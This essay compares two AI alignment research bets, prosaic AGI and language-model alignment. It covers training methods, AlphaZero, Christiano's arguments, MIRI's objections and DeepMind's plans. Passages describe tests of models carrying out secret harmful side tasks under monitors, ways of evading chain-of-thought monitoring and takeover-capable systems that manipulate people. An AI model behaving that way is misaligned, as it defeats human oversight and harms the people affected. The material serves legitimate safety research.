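# Prosaic alignment and language-model alignment: two research bets on what powerful AI will be

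## Background: how today's AI systems are built and what it means to bet on them

In 2016, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano put forward the prosaic bet, the working assumption that powerful AI will come from scaling up some known machine-learning methods, without any qualitatively new idea about intelligence. The language-model bet is the narrower assumption that powerful AI will be a chat-tuned transformer language model much like today's ChatGPT or Claude, or an agent built on one.

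Both bets belong to AI alignment, the study of how to build AI systems that try to do what the people running them want. Alignment researchers are most concerned with transformative systems, which could change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Nobody has built one yet, so researchers have to guess what kind of system it will be, and their guess affects which projects seem worth doing.

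*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor et al., 2016) sets out a programme that suits the prosaic bet. It has eight research areas, some about specifying what a system should value and some about tolerating errors. Any solution must apply to machine-learning systems much more capable than those of 2016, which rules out methods that work only until the system discovers some fact or comes up with some strategy. This requirement is not specific to text or conversation, and the paper predates the transformer.

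One project that suits the language-model bet is a monitor that reads the reasoning a model writes before it acts. Anthropic (2026), the company that makes Claude, describes tests of such monitoring in its Transparency Hub. Testers gave a model an ordinary job and a harmful side task to carry out in secret while an automated monitor watched. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model, almost never succeeded when the monitor could read its reasoning. When the reasoning was hidden from the monitor, Haiku succeeded 6% of the time on one test and the larger Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded 49% of the time. The method looks useful, but it needs a system that reasons in readable text.

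### How developers build a language model

The leading companies publish little about their methods, but the Institute of Foundation Models, at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, publishes nearly everything. Its *K2-Horizon* (2026) documents a family of six models along with their data, code and training logs. The models are competitive with good open models of their size, though they are not the strongest of 2026.

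Underneath is a neural network, which is a long calculation with adjustable numbers in it. Numbers go in, pass through layers of simple arithmetic, and other numbers come out. The adjustable ones are the weights, or parameters, and the largest K2-Horizon model has about 375 billion of them. Nobody sets these by hand. They start out random, and a procedure called gradient descent improves them. A program runs the network on some examples and calculates a single number, the loss, for how wrong the outputs were. It then works out, for each weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. In symbols:

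θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ is the set of all the weights, L is the loss, ∇L is its slope and η is the step size. Training repeats this update a very large number of times. Deep learning is training networks with many layers this way.

The K2-Horizon networks are transformers, a design from 2017. A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its characteristic component is the attention layer, which calculates how relevant each earlier token is to the current one and mixes in more information from the more relevant ones. Sebastian Raschka explains in *Beyond Standard LLMs* (2025) that a text of n tokens needs an n-by-n table of relevances, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. Developers therefore keep modifying attention. Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, built its 2.8-trillion-parameter K3 on its own variant (Kimi, 2026).

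Pretraining comes first and uses most of the computing power. At every position in a text, the network outputs a probability for each token that might come next. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), averaged over the text. To lower the loss, the network has to learn grammar, facts, programming languages and much else, and the K2 team attributes most of the finished model's knowledge to this stage. Its largest model was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific literature in many languages. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text and more than a billion images for Claude Opus 5. A growing share of pretraining data is synthetic, meaning that AI models produced it. Roughly 10 trillion tokens of the K2-Horizon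 pretraining data are synthetic, and Anthropic uses synthetic data too.

A pretrained model continues text. Given a question, it may continue with more questions, as if the page were an exam paper. To turn it into an assistant, developers first train it to imitate good responses to example requests. They then use reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, something scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026), a tutorial, describes the usual version for assistants, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers, a second network called the reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. OpenAI used RLHF on InstructGPT and brought the result to the public with ChatGPT in November 2022, as *From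 BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) recounts. Alignment researchers have always worried that the score measures what people approve of when they look at an answer, which can differ from what they would want if they knew more.

In mathematics and programming, a program can check the answer or run the code, so nobody has to judge the result. The K2 team applied this idea to a fairly wide range of tasks. It trained five specialists from its largest model, one each for search, knowledge work, tool use and scientific reasoning, and one for following instructions and abstaining. Each specialist acted in an environment such as a sandbox (a sealed-off computer) or a conversation with a simulated user. A verifier scored the outcome, and training favoured whatever had succeeded. The team then merged the specialists' weights into one model, which took a few minutes, and used more demonstrations to repair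 the remaining gaps. Post-training took 13.3 days in total, including 4.7 days of reinforcement learning.

Training of this sort also changed what models write. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, showed that a model gets better at mathematics and code if it learns to write out long reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers and can use more tokens for that reasoning. Each token the model writes becomes part of its input for the next, so the text serves as working memory. A monitor can also read this text. A model with recurrent depth, which runs its internal state through the same layers repeatedly, could largely do without writing its reasoning out.

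An agent is the same kind of model running in a loop. A surrounding program, the harness, passes the model's output to tools such as a terminal or a web browser and feeds the results back as new input. For example, Kimi gave K3 up to 24 hours in a sandbox to speed up low-level code for graphics chips. The harness can also affect how well the model works. Kimi trained K3 with its earlier reasoning always included in the input, and warns that its output quality may become highly unstable if a harness fails to pass that reasoning back.

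### AlphaZero: deep learning without human text

Most of the steps above are specific to language models, and deep learning can do without nearly all of them. AlphaZero, a game-playing system from the laboratory DeepMind, is the clearest demonstration. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) gave it the rules of chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, but no human games to learn from.

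AlphaZero's network takes a board position and produces two outputs. One is p, a probability for each possible move. The other is v, an estimate of how the game will end, on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. A tree search then explores continuations from the position, favouring moves that the network rates highly, that have led to good positions so far, and that the search has not yet tried often. Out of the search comes a second set of move probabilities, π, which is usually better than the network's first guess because it rests on looking ahead. AlphaZero picks its moves from π, for both sides, until the game ends with some result z. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights to reduce

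(z − v)² − π·log p

plus a small penalty on large weights. The first term pulls the network's estimate towards the real result, and the second pulls its move probabilities towards those of the search. A better network makes for a better search, which in turn gives the network something better to imitate.

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish at chess after four hours of training, with 5,000 specialised chips generating games throughout. Stockfish was a world-champion program that relied on evaluation rules people had refined by hand for decades. The fully trained version of AlphaZero lost none of the games in a 100-game match against it. AlphaZero examined 80 thousand positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million, so its advantage lay in choosing which positions to examine. DeepMind used one design for all three games but trained a new network for each, and the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points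 out that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

AlphaZero has no chain of thought. It searches a tree of positions with numbers attached, so a monitor that reads written reasoning would have nothing to read. RLHF has no role either, because the rules of the game determine the score. If someone scaled up a descendant of AlphaZero into transformative AI, the language-model bet would fail, but the prosaic bet would succeed because neural networks, gradient descent, self-play and tree search are all known methods.

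Scott Alexander's 2026 Astral Codex Ten essay *New Paradigms Won't Save You* describes AI methods as an evolutionary tree. Its landmarks include neural networks in the 1950s, modern deep learning around 2010, the transformer in 2017, RLHF and chatbots in 2022, and chain of thought in 2024. AlphaZero and Claude both descend from deep learning but sit on different branches after it. The language-model bet covers one recent branch, and the prosaic bet also covers the older parts of the tree around it.

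### What "architecture" refers to

Disputes about the two bets are often disagreements over whether the "architecture" of AI will change. Strictly, the word means the structure of the network, but people also use it for the training objective, the training data and the way the system is run. Developers can change each of these while keeping the others mostly fixed.

K2-Horizon includes two models that were trained on the same 22-trillion-token corpus by the same recipe but differ in network structure. One is dense, so every weight takes part in processing every token. The other is a mixture of experts, in which most layers hold 100 small subnetworks each and a router selects eight of them for each token. It uses about a seventh as many weights per token as the dense model, yet matches it or comes within a few points of it on every benchmark. A researcher who traces calculations inside the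 network would certainly notice the difference, though one who studies how chatbots behave might never do so.

The training objective is harder to isolate. Raschka's example is LLaDA, a language model with nearly the same structure as Meta's Llama 3 but a different training task. LLaDA learns to fill in tokens hidden at random throughout a text, so it can later produce an answer by filling in many blanks at once, whereas Llama writes from left to right. This required one structural change, because LLaDA has to see the tokens on both sides of a gap and Llama sees only the earlier ones. The two models were also trained on different data.

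One experiment comes close to isolating the effect of training data. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a 13-billion-parameter model, talkie, on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. They also trained a "modern twin" with the same structure and amount of computation on text from today's web. The two did about equally well on basic language understanding and numeracy. Talkie did worse on knowledge, but removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. Levine and colleagues suspect that bad scans of old print and a different mix of subjects explain the rest. The separation is incomplete because some later text got through the filter, and talkie has some information about the United Nations.

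Changing how a system is run leaves its weights unchanged. *How Much Weight Can Your LLM Bench?*, a November 2026 benchmark of work on the weights of language models, includes one model, Qwen3.8-27B, both with and without its written reasoning. It scored 7.5 with reasoning and 4.1 without, but the confidence interval for the difference just reaches zero, so the gain may be luck. Raschka gives a more striking example, a 32-billion-parameter coding model called Code World Model. Answering normally, it performs about as well as a competing model with 20 billion parameters. When it produces several candidate answers and uses automatically written tests to choose among them, it slightly outperforms one nearly four times its size.

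AlphaZero differs from a chatbot in all of these respects, while K2-Horizon's two models differ from each other in only one. A prediction that "the architecture will change" could mean either kind of difference, so it is hard to tell what it implies for alignment research unless the person making it is more specific.

### Working assumptions and forecasts

In this debate, betting on a kind of system means doing research that is useful mainly if powerful AI turns out to be that kind of system. A researcher can make such a bet without believing that this will probably happen. A forecast only states how probable an outcome is, while the merit of a bet also depends on how valuable the research would be under each outcome and what else the researcher could be doing.

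Suppose a researcher gives a 30% chance that powerful AI will be a chat-tuned language model. If it is, work on monitors for written reasoning would be worth 10 units, because researchers can test such monitors on real systems today. If it isn't, the work would be worth 1 unit, because a few of the lessons would carry over. A more general project would be worth 3 units either way. The work on monitors has an expected value of 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 1 = 3.7, so it is the better choice even though the researcher thinks its central assumption is probably false. With these values, it is the better choice at any probability above about 22%.

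A critic who argues that language models will probably never become transformative AI has therefore not shown that the language-model bet is a mistake. The critic would also need to show that their chance of doing so is very low, that little of the work would be useful if the assumption proved false, or that some neglected alternative is better. It is at least as easy to make the opposite error, and come to believe an assumption without any new evidence after working for five years as if it were true.

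## The prosaic bet: powerful AI from known machine-learning methods

Christiano published the bet on 19 November 2016, in a blog post about what alignment researchers should work on. He completed a doctorate in learning theory the next year and went to OpenAI, where he eventually ran the language-model alignment team (Filan, 2021). The post is about a quite different kind of system from a language model.

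### The system Christiano described

Christiano called powerful AI built with known machine-learning methods "prosaic AGI" (artificial general intelligence). He describes it as a system that can replicate human behaviour, and says that building it would require no qualitatively new ideas about "how intelligence works" and turn up no "unknown unknowns". Its developers would still learn things such as which of the known approaches works and how to set up the training, but they wouldn't gain a new understanding of what intelligence is.

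Christiano sketched how known machine-learning methods might lead to powerful AI. A large neural network might replicate "fast" human cognition, presumably the judgements people make without stopping to think. Connecting it to simple mechanisms, such as attention and short- and long-term memory, might give an architecture capable of human-level thought. Some variant of reinforcement learning might then train that architecture to actually think at that level. He claimed only that these steps were plausible. Ten years later, he quotes them in *Returning to ARC* (2026), which announces his return to the Alignment Research Center, and he calls the old post "a good description of 2026".

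He expected developers to rely on reinforcement learning to go beyond human level, because extending other frameworks that far would take new ideas. His example was a decentralised autonomous organisation, roughly a company run by software, trained to maximise its profit. A powerful one could make and sell cheaper widgets, but it could also influence governments and extort and manipulate people. Its shareholders might benefit while they controlled its hardware and reward signal and the law could still restrain it. As these organisations improved, they would become more powerful than their owners and the police. Nobody knew how to use reinforcement learning to make them do what their shareholders wanted rather than maximise an easily calculated number.

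In Christiano's scenario, which involves no chatbots, developers could keep prosaic AGI systems under close control. But anyone who skimped on the precautions would gain an economic advantage, and a few who did so might overtake the careful majority. Christiano thought the world would probably cope, but he still considered the risk unreasonably high and argued that prosaic AGI should probably be the largest focus of alignment research.

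### Starting before anyone has built it

Christiano argued that work on aligning prosaic AGI was not premature, even though nobody had built such a system, because researchers were short of ideas and having the system in front of them wouldn't supply many. Somebody could already write down code for prosaic AGI and say that it might work with enough computing power and a lot of fiddling, but nobody knew what code to write for the alignment proposals of the time. That difficulty had little to do with details such as the network's structure or the optimisation method. Seeing the finished system might let researchers work several times faster, but that would not help much if they didn't know where to start. Even if the right approach depended entirely on some unknown detail, knowing it in advance would speed up the work by a factor of at most one divided by the probability of the most likely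 case.

Christiano's own main proposal, iterated amplification, shows where this argument is vulnerable. A person answers hard questions with the help of several copies of a model. Developers train a new model to imitate the combined result, and the cycle repeats with the new model as the helper. The loop resembles AlphaZero's, with the assisted person in place of the tree search. In the preface to his series on the method, quoted in the LessWrong post *Is Iterated Amplification still a current alignment paradigm that's being pursued?*, Christiano aims it at a very broad target, the alignment problem "posed by scaled-up versions of modern ML systems".

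*Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* objects that the scheme has too many free variables. Whenever Christiano settled one to answer an objection, the critic thought other difficulties got worse, and could find no consistent setting of all the variables that would make the scheme work. A method that doesn't depend on the details may be robust, or it may not yet be specified precisely enough for the details to matter.

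Christiano had partly anticipated this objection. The 2016 post sets the modest first goal of finding an approach that works for at least one setting of the unknown details, and leaves for later how sensitive the approach is to those details. But the critic argues that even this goal was out of reach, so the reply only works if somebody eventually writes down a coherent version of the approach.

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says that his 2016 post put too much weight on inventing new methods and that he underrated scientific understanding, which he now thinks should be the large majority of alignment work. Much of that understanding requires studying trained models. For example, nobody in 2016 could have measured how often Claude Opus 5.5 completes a secret task without a monitor noticing, whether or not the monitor can read its written reasoning. So the claim that work can start early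 holds up fairly well for inventing methods but rather badly for studying how trained systems behave.

### How likely, and how soon

Christiano put the chance of prosaic AGI above 10%. He saw no convincing argument against it, and over the previous 30 years learning algorithms with a lot of computation and data had done surprisingly well compared with approaches that required an understanding of how to think. He also thought that someone forced in 1990 to write down a concrete way that AGI might work could easily have put 10–20% on the cluster of methods he was now calling prosaic. If asked instead to guess what prosaic AGI would look like, he thought, they could have given that cluster 20–40%.

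The 1990 prediction is hypothetical, and "could easily have" is a lenient standard for a guess reconstructed 26 years later. Expert systems, which follow rules that people write by hand, were a serious rival at the time. But the thought experiment only has to show that the broad kind of system can be guessed decades ahead with a probability high enough to act on, and halving the numbers would still leave 5–10%.

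A more basic objection is that known methods lack something essential, so the field must first find a new paradigm. *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* replies that people have looked hard for one. They have tried learning rules modelled on biological neurons, networks with learned optimisers inside them, and language models that rewrite their own training data or devise their own programming lessons. According to the essay, these mostly don't work very well, and the advances that do work usually fit into existing methods. Having models produce training data now works well enough to be routine, which counts against the claim that the alternatives mostly fail. But it supports the claim that successful ones get absorbed, since K2-Horizon, which was trained on a great deal of such data, is still a transformer that predicts the next token.

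Christiano's other reason for attending to the prosaic case concerned timing. He guessed that an hour of alignment work was perhaps ten times as important if AI arrived within 15 years as it would be if AI arrived later, on the basis of diminishing returns. A comment on *expected ethical value of a career in ai safety*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, suggests a simple model of this kind, in which each doubling of the field's total effort removes the same amount of risk. If E is the total effort by the time powerful AI arrives and each doubling removes x, the risk removed grows as x·log₂E. The value of one more hour is then the slope of that curve:

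x / (E ln 2)

An hour of work is therefore worth ten times as much if the field gets only a tenth as much done. A tenth seems a reasonable guess for a small but growing field if powerful AI arrives early.

The weighting matters because prosaic AGI was also much likelier if AI came soon, when there would be less time for anyone to have a new idea. Take some invented numbers. Say there is a 20% chance that AI arrives within 15 years, in which case it is prosaic with probability 50%, and an 80% chance that it arrives later, in which case the probability is 10%. The plain chance of prosaic AGI is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 18%. Counting the early cases ten times over gives

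(10 × 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1) / (10 × 0.2 + 0.8) ≈ 39%

A researcher could therefore put the odds that AI will need new ideas at more than four to one and still have good reason to give the prosaic case nearly two-fifths of their attention. The weak point is the factor of ten, which assumes that rushed work is as good as any other. If alignment needs 30 years of slow conceptual progress, an extra hour of work in the early scenario may contribute almost nothing.

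### If powerful AI turns out to be something else

Christiano thought that the work would keep much of its value even if the bet failed. Whatever people eventually build will probably use many of the same techniques as a prosaic system, and somebody will have to deal with any alignment difficulties those techniques cause. He also thought it was easier to make progress with a concrete model than without one, even for someone who was sure that at least one big conceptual change was coming. He made the same case for iterated amplification in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, an August 2019 interview, saying that it might not be the answer but that its subproblems were likely to overlap with ones that would be important later.

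If the first powerful AI were closely modelled on the brain, some of its ingredients would already be part of machine learning, such as reinforcement learning, predictive learning and explicit planning, while others would be mostly missing from today's popular algorithms. Anyone who had worked on rewards that measure the wrong thing would face the same problem in this AI.

A solution developed on current models may not work on future systems, even if they share most of the same ingredients. For example, recurrent depth could defeat a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning while leaving nearly everything else about the model unchanged. Christiano's argument is mostly about problems recurring, and it is persuasive on that point, but it gives much weaker grounds for expecting a particular solution to keep working.

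### Whether it can be done at all

The deepest disagreement was with researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), some of whom thought aligning prosaic AGI was probably infeasible. They wanted a much better understanding of intelligence first.

They argue, roughly, that programmers understand a method they write themselves better than one a network learns. Someone who writes a game-playing program around minimax, the rule of choosing the move whose worst outcome is least bad, can follow its planning step by step and knows why it makes each move. Someone who trains a neural network to play knows only that it has played well so far. The same goes for harder puzzles, such as how to reason under uncertainty about mathematics. A network trained to predict mathematical results may do the job, but the programmer still won't understand how such reasoning works. This hardly matters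 for a game, but tests in safe conditions can't show how a system that could take over the world will behave once it has the chance.

Later writers have made the point about having only one chance more specific. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* attributes to Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and John Wentworth the view that capabilities will jump sharply at AGI, which would leave little opportunity to learn from mistakes. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* concludes that at least some parts of the design will have to rest on a theory of cognition that works on the first high-stakes attempt. It also warns that a science of AI would probably make AI more powerful well before it solved alignment, which is a problem for anyone who hopes deeper theory is the safe route.

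Christiano replied that "this can't be done" is an extremely hard claim to establish, because it covers every method anyone might ever think of. It's like claiming that nobody can break into a particular computer system. He concluded that no one should be confident that the problem is infeasible. This is a fair reply to a claim of impossibility, but MIRI can be pessimistic without claiming that, as long as it expects that nobody will find a method in time.

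The 2019 interview helps to explain why Christiano wasn't more worried about that. In his experience, clearly stated algorithmic problems tend to be either impossible for a reason that can be shown or soluble with a manageable amount of work, and AI Impacts summarise him as giving at least a one-in-three chance of solving AI safety on paper in advance. He mentioned factoring large numbers as an exception, because people have worked on it for a very long time and made gradual progress. Messier problems, he said, are less likely to be impossible and more likely to need a lot of work. Alignment looks fairly messy, so it could easily be neither solved nor proved impossible by the time it matters.

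Christiano also thought it would be useful to prove that aligning prosaic AGI is infeasible. Such a proof would show that nobody could solve alignment after building prosaic AGI, so safety would depend on people agreeing not to build it. He thought how bad this would be depended on whether the proof could persuade people. A clear argument that improvising was bound to fail might lead many developers to hold back. But if the problem were insoluble and nobody could ever explain why better than MIRI already had, he might become almost as pessimistic as MIRI was.

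After ten years, the disagreement remains unsettled. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano estimates a 20–30% chance that existing methods for alignment and control will break down before AI is broadly superhuman, meaning that developers can no longer get competitive work out of a system without it taking over. The other 70–80% isn't all safe, since developers may have adequate methods and apply them badly. One commenter doubts that there are any substantial "existing methods", arguing that most of what goes by the name is ordinary reinforcement learning with hand-adjusted rewards, and that models behave about as they would if their developers had no particular interest in alignment.

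According to *Alignment is not solved*, today's methods would stop working once people can't follow what a model is doing, though its author thinks the problem increasingly looks solvable. People can still read and understand what models produce, and they rely on this to make training data, review transcripts and measure progress. Without that understanding, training will feel like raising a score that nobody can inspect or fully trust. The author's team spent much of 2025 on overseeing hard tasks with no clear-cut answer and made little progress.

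Christiano's current project at ARC aims to find mechanistic explanations of why trained networks behave as they do, and to use these to predict how a network will behave in new situations and to train it better. He agrees with the MIRI critics that the incomprehensibility of neural networks is at the root of the problem. But he wants a theory of the network that gradient descent has produced, whereas they wanted a theory of intelligence that would let people build a different kind of system. He still accepts the prosaic bet, which he proposed, and is pursuing this work in case the usual methods for aligning prosaic systems fail. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before superhuman AI makes its researchers' labour obsolete.

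### What counts as a known method?

Which methods count as "known" depends on the date. In a LessWrong discussion in December 2025, one participant pointed out that any technique becomes prosaic once it stops being "new and shiny", and suggested including the date in the term, as in "2025!Prosaic AI" or "2025-12-17!Prosaic AI". Another didn't want to end up talking about "the models previously known as prosaic", and disliked the word altogether because it has no connection to any technical feature.

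The complaint is justified, because later statements of the bet have moved the date by which a method must be known. Christiano's preface refers to "modern" systems. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) compares ways to align AI built "under the current machine learning paradigm". By 2020, that paradigm included transformers and large language models, which nobody had built in 2016. Without a fixed date, a bet on known methods can hardly be wrong, because the methods behind powerful AI will be known by the time it arrives.

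Writing K(t) for the set of ideas known at date t, the dated bet says that powerful AI needs nothing outside K(t). Ideas accumulate, so K(2016) is contained in K(2026), and therefore

P(bet dated 2016) ≤ P(bet dated 2026)

A researcher who starts now can bet on the methods known in 2026, which is easier than betting on those known in 2016. Someone who wants to credit Christiano with foresight has to judge his bet by the 2016 methods and check whether anything added since then was a qualitatively new idea.

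Most of the methods behind today's reasoning models resemble ones that were known when Christiano wrote his post. Neural networks and gradient descent were long established. The transformer came later, but translation systems already used attention, and Christiano included it in his sketch. AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, had learned first from human games and then by playing against itself. Developers now train reasoning models in broadly the same way, with text instead of Go. RLHF is another use of reinforcement learning, and the first well-known experiments with it followed within a year of the post. Chain of thought serves the same purpose as the short-term memory in the sketch.

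In the post, Christiano doesn't foresee how much a network would learn just from predicting text. His two phrasings apply differently to this result. Next-word prediction was an old technique, so its success involved no qualitatively new idea about intelligence. It is harder to say whether that success was an "unknown unknown". Few people in 2016 expected a text predictor to write working programs, but people at the time could have described an experiment to test whether one would.

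The methods of 2026 are probably prosaic as of 2016 by the standard Christiano set, which is whether they rely on new ideas about intelligence. They would not be prosaic if the standard were new techniques, because the transformer came after 2016. The judgement is easier to make now than it would have been then, since almost any idea seems obvious once it has worked. It would be more convincing if somebody had written down in 2016 what would count as a new idea.

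### Google DeepMind's version of the bet

The fullest recent statement of the broad bet comes from Google DeepMind, and it deals with part of this problem by describing the methods. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, call their first assumption "current paradigm continuation". It holds that the current paradigm will remain the dominant way of increasing AI capability for the foreseeable future. They define the paradigm as a set of techniques built on three ideas:

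1. Scaling up computation and data is important.
2. Learning and search are the central means of turning computation and data into ability.
3. Algorithmic innovations matter because they let learning and search use computation and data more efficiently.

Their examples are large language models and game-playing systems that combine deep reinforcement learning with search. They also count the tools and agent software that people build around models, and want their approach to keep working when these change.

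Much of their research plan follows from the second idea alone, and that part doesn't require the system to be a chatbot. Learning and search both need a signal that distinguishes good actions from bad ones. People can't supply this unaided once a system is more capable than they are, so Shah and colleagues want AI to help with the judging, which they call amplified oversight. The signal will take a lot of resources to produce, and it will cover only the kinds of action that come up in training. They therefore also want to look for cases where the system fails and train on them, and to use lightweight monitors that flag the most suspicious outputs for full review.

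Shah and colleagues name two ways the assumption could be false. The current paradigm could "hit a wall", meaning that progress becomes very slow before AI can cause severe harm. Or a new paradigm could replace the current one.

Shah and colleagues make three claims against the view that AI progress will stall. They argue that growth in computation, data and algorithmic efficiency has driven progress so far, that all three can plausibly keep growing at their recent rates until about 2030, and that this growth will keep producing more capable systems. The past growth is well documented. The computation used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year between 2010 and 2024, and the amount needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. For the years to 2030, they rely on a study of four possible bottlenecks: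 electricity, chips, data and the time signals take to pass through a very deep network. The study concluded that a training run 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's was feasible by 2030. The claim that growth will keep producing more capable systems rests mainly on the track record. Shah and colleagues say it would be surprising if the pattern stopped, but grant that it might.

The other three claims are about competition from a new paradigm. The first is that the current paradigm has a large head start in money and trained people. Nvidia, the main supplier of the chips, had grown about thirtyfold in five years, and Coursera's AI courses drew 6.8 million enrolments in 2023. Shah and colleagues also argue that investors have less reason to fund alternatives while the current paradigm keeps producing results, and that no mature alternative is nearly as promising. They acknowledge that a cheaper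 alternative becomes more attractive if costs keep growing exponentially. They call their case on the lack of alternatives "not decisive", because science has had many paradigm shifts and they can't know about everything people are working on.

These six claims depend on one another. The argument about investors holds only if the current paradigm keeps delivering, because a stall would send money and talent elsewhere. Shah and colleagues say that their approach would "fail relatively gracefully" in that case, because AI progress would probably slow and the danger would fall with it. That would be true of a long stall, but much less so of a short one that ended when somebody found a better method. The head start in trained people may not last either. Shah and colleagues also consider it plausible that AI will automate research and development, and automated researchers could explore unfashionable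 ideas far more cheaply than people can.

Shah and colleagues say that if a new paradigm took over, many of their plans "will no longer be appropriate" and they would have to rethink their approach fundamentally. They are much more pessimistic than Christiano, who expected important similarities whatever people ended up building. Part of the reason is that a company needs plans it could put into practice at short notice, so Shah and colleagues concentrate on measures that fit easily into the way developers train models now. They also limit the paper's focus to foundation models, meaning large general-purpose models, that learn by gradient descent. Their plans aren't meant for game-playing systems such as AlphaZero, though these belong to the same paradigm.

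The two definitions also use different criteria. Christiano's depends on what people have to discover, and it excludes any system that requires a qualitatively new idea about intelligence. Shah and colleagues' depends on how the system gets its abilities. They expect algorithmic innovation and count it as part of the paradigm, however original, provided the result still relies on learning and search at scale. They would exclude, for example, systems that hardly learn and emulations of human brains made by uploading. Their case also relies on a higher probability than Christiano's. He thought a chance above 10% was enough to justify the work, while Shah and colleagues treat the current paradigm as the most plausible route to highly capable AI.

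## The language-model bet and the assumptions inside it

The narrower bet formed over about two years, as language models became the most capable general AI systems that researchers could study. It had no single founding post like the one Christiano wrote for the prosaic bet.

### How the bet formed

Before 2021, people who wrote about alignment mostly had in mind a system that takes physical actions on someone's behalf, such as a cleaning robot. In *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021), Kenton, Everitt and colleagues at DeepMind turned to systems that can only output text, shortly after OpenAI's GPT-3 had shown how much such a system could do. They argued for aligning language agents first, partly because an agent that can only write has fewer ways to take control of its surroundings, and people may find its explanations easier to follow than a robot's. Language systems were also improving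 quickly, and companies can release software sooner than physical products. They therefore treated language models as the systems to align, rather than as stand-ins for something else.

Their point about restricted actions is now out of date. They noted that someone could connect a language agent's output to machinery, and today's agents already act through tools.

Later in 2021, Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic took both views in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. They shared the worry that extremely capable AI might need quite different methods, and thought an aligned system at the current level of capability would be the best starting point for studying that problem. But they also wanted to align their current model, and argued that anyone who can work on a problem directly needs a good excuse not to. They called a model aligned if it was helpful, honest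 and harmless. They warned that developers might train advanced models with a mixture of methods, in which case prompt-based techniques might not carry over easily.

Steven Byrnes expects powerful AI to work more like a brain. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he complains that after ChatGPT's release, language models became the only thing anyone talked about, and people started saying "AI" when they meant language models.

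The clearest statement of the bet came in January 2023, in *Conditioning Predictive Models* by Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues. They thought it "at least quite plausible" that the first human-level AGI would be a predictive model, probably similar in structure to the language models of the time. They wanted to align such models and then use them to produce alignment research, which would help with the more capable models that came next. But they conceded in a footnote that "all bets are off" if a new paradigm displaced pretraining followed by fine-tuning.

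### Six assumptions

The bet combines at least six assumptions about powerful AI:

1. Its network is a transformer.
2. It produces text one token at a time.
3. It learns from human data before any reinforcement learning.
4. Training gives it the character of an assistant.
5. It reasons in readable text.
6. Its weights stay fixed once training is over.

Any of these could fail while the others hold, and a typical alignment method needs only one or two of them.

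Some interpretability research, which studies what happens inside networks, depends on the transformer. The best-known example is the induction head, a piece of circuitry in the attention layers that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes the token that followed it more likely. If a story has mentioned "Mrs Dalloway", an induction head raises the probability of "Dalloway" after the next "Mrs". A network without attention would probably also need a way to copy, but researchers would have to find it from scratch.

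Context distillation needs text that comes one token at a time. Askell and colleagues found that they could get a pretrained model to act as an assistant by putting 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words in all, in front of the user's request. This used up most of the model's input, so they trained a new model to behave as if the conversations were there. Write C for the conversations, p for the original model's probabilities and q for the new model's. At each position t in a text, training reduces

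Σᵥ p(v | C, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) · log [ p(v | C, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) / q(v | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) ]

where v runs over the tokens that could come next. The sum is zero when the new model, without the conversations, gives the same probabilities as the old one with them. In practice, the team stored the 50 likeliest tokens at each position and lumped the rest together. LLaDA, which fills in blanks all over a text, doesn't work from left to right, so somebody would have to rebuild the method around the predictions that it does make.

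Hubinger and colleagues' method, careful conditioning, needs pretraining on human data. They think of a language model as predicting which documents exist in the world, so a user can get better work from it by supplying the opening of a document that only a good researcher would have written. They tried this on GPT-3.5. Given the title of a paper presenting a full solution to the alignment problem, the model generated text saying there was no single solution. When the title also labeled the paper as an ARC technical report, the output at least looked like an attempt at one. The method selects among things that people have written or might write. AlphaZero was trained without any human writing, so a user would have nothing to select from.

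The assistant character matters for behaviour that developers haven't demonstrated. None of the 14 conversations showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request or resisting manipulation, yet Askell and colleagues observed that their models often avoided harmful behaviour anyway. They attributed this to the "personality" that the conversations gave the model. Shaping a character is an efficient method if the model keeps that character across many situations, but much less useful if it doesn't. Hubinger and colleagues, who give the strongest statement of the language-model bet, reject the assumption that the model should play an AI character, as most chatbots now do. A model that predicts what an AI would write may predict a dangerous AI, so they want it to predict people instead.

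Monitoring a model's chain of thought depends on readable reasoning. Recurrent depth could remove that reasoning, and training could gradually make it less readable. Koller (2026) proves in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* that reinforcement learning on checkable tasks puts no limit on how far the written reasoning can drift from normal language.

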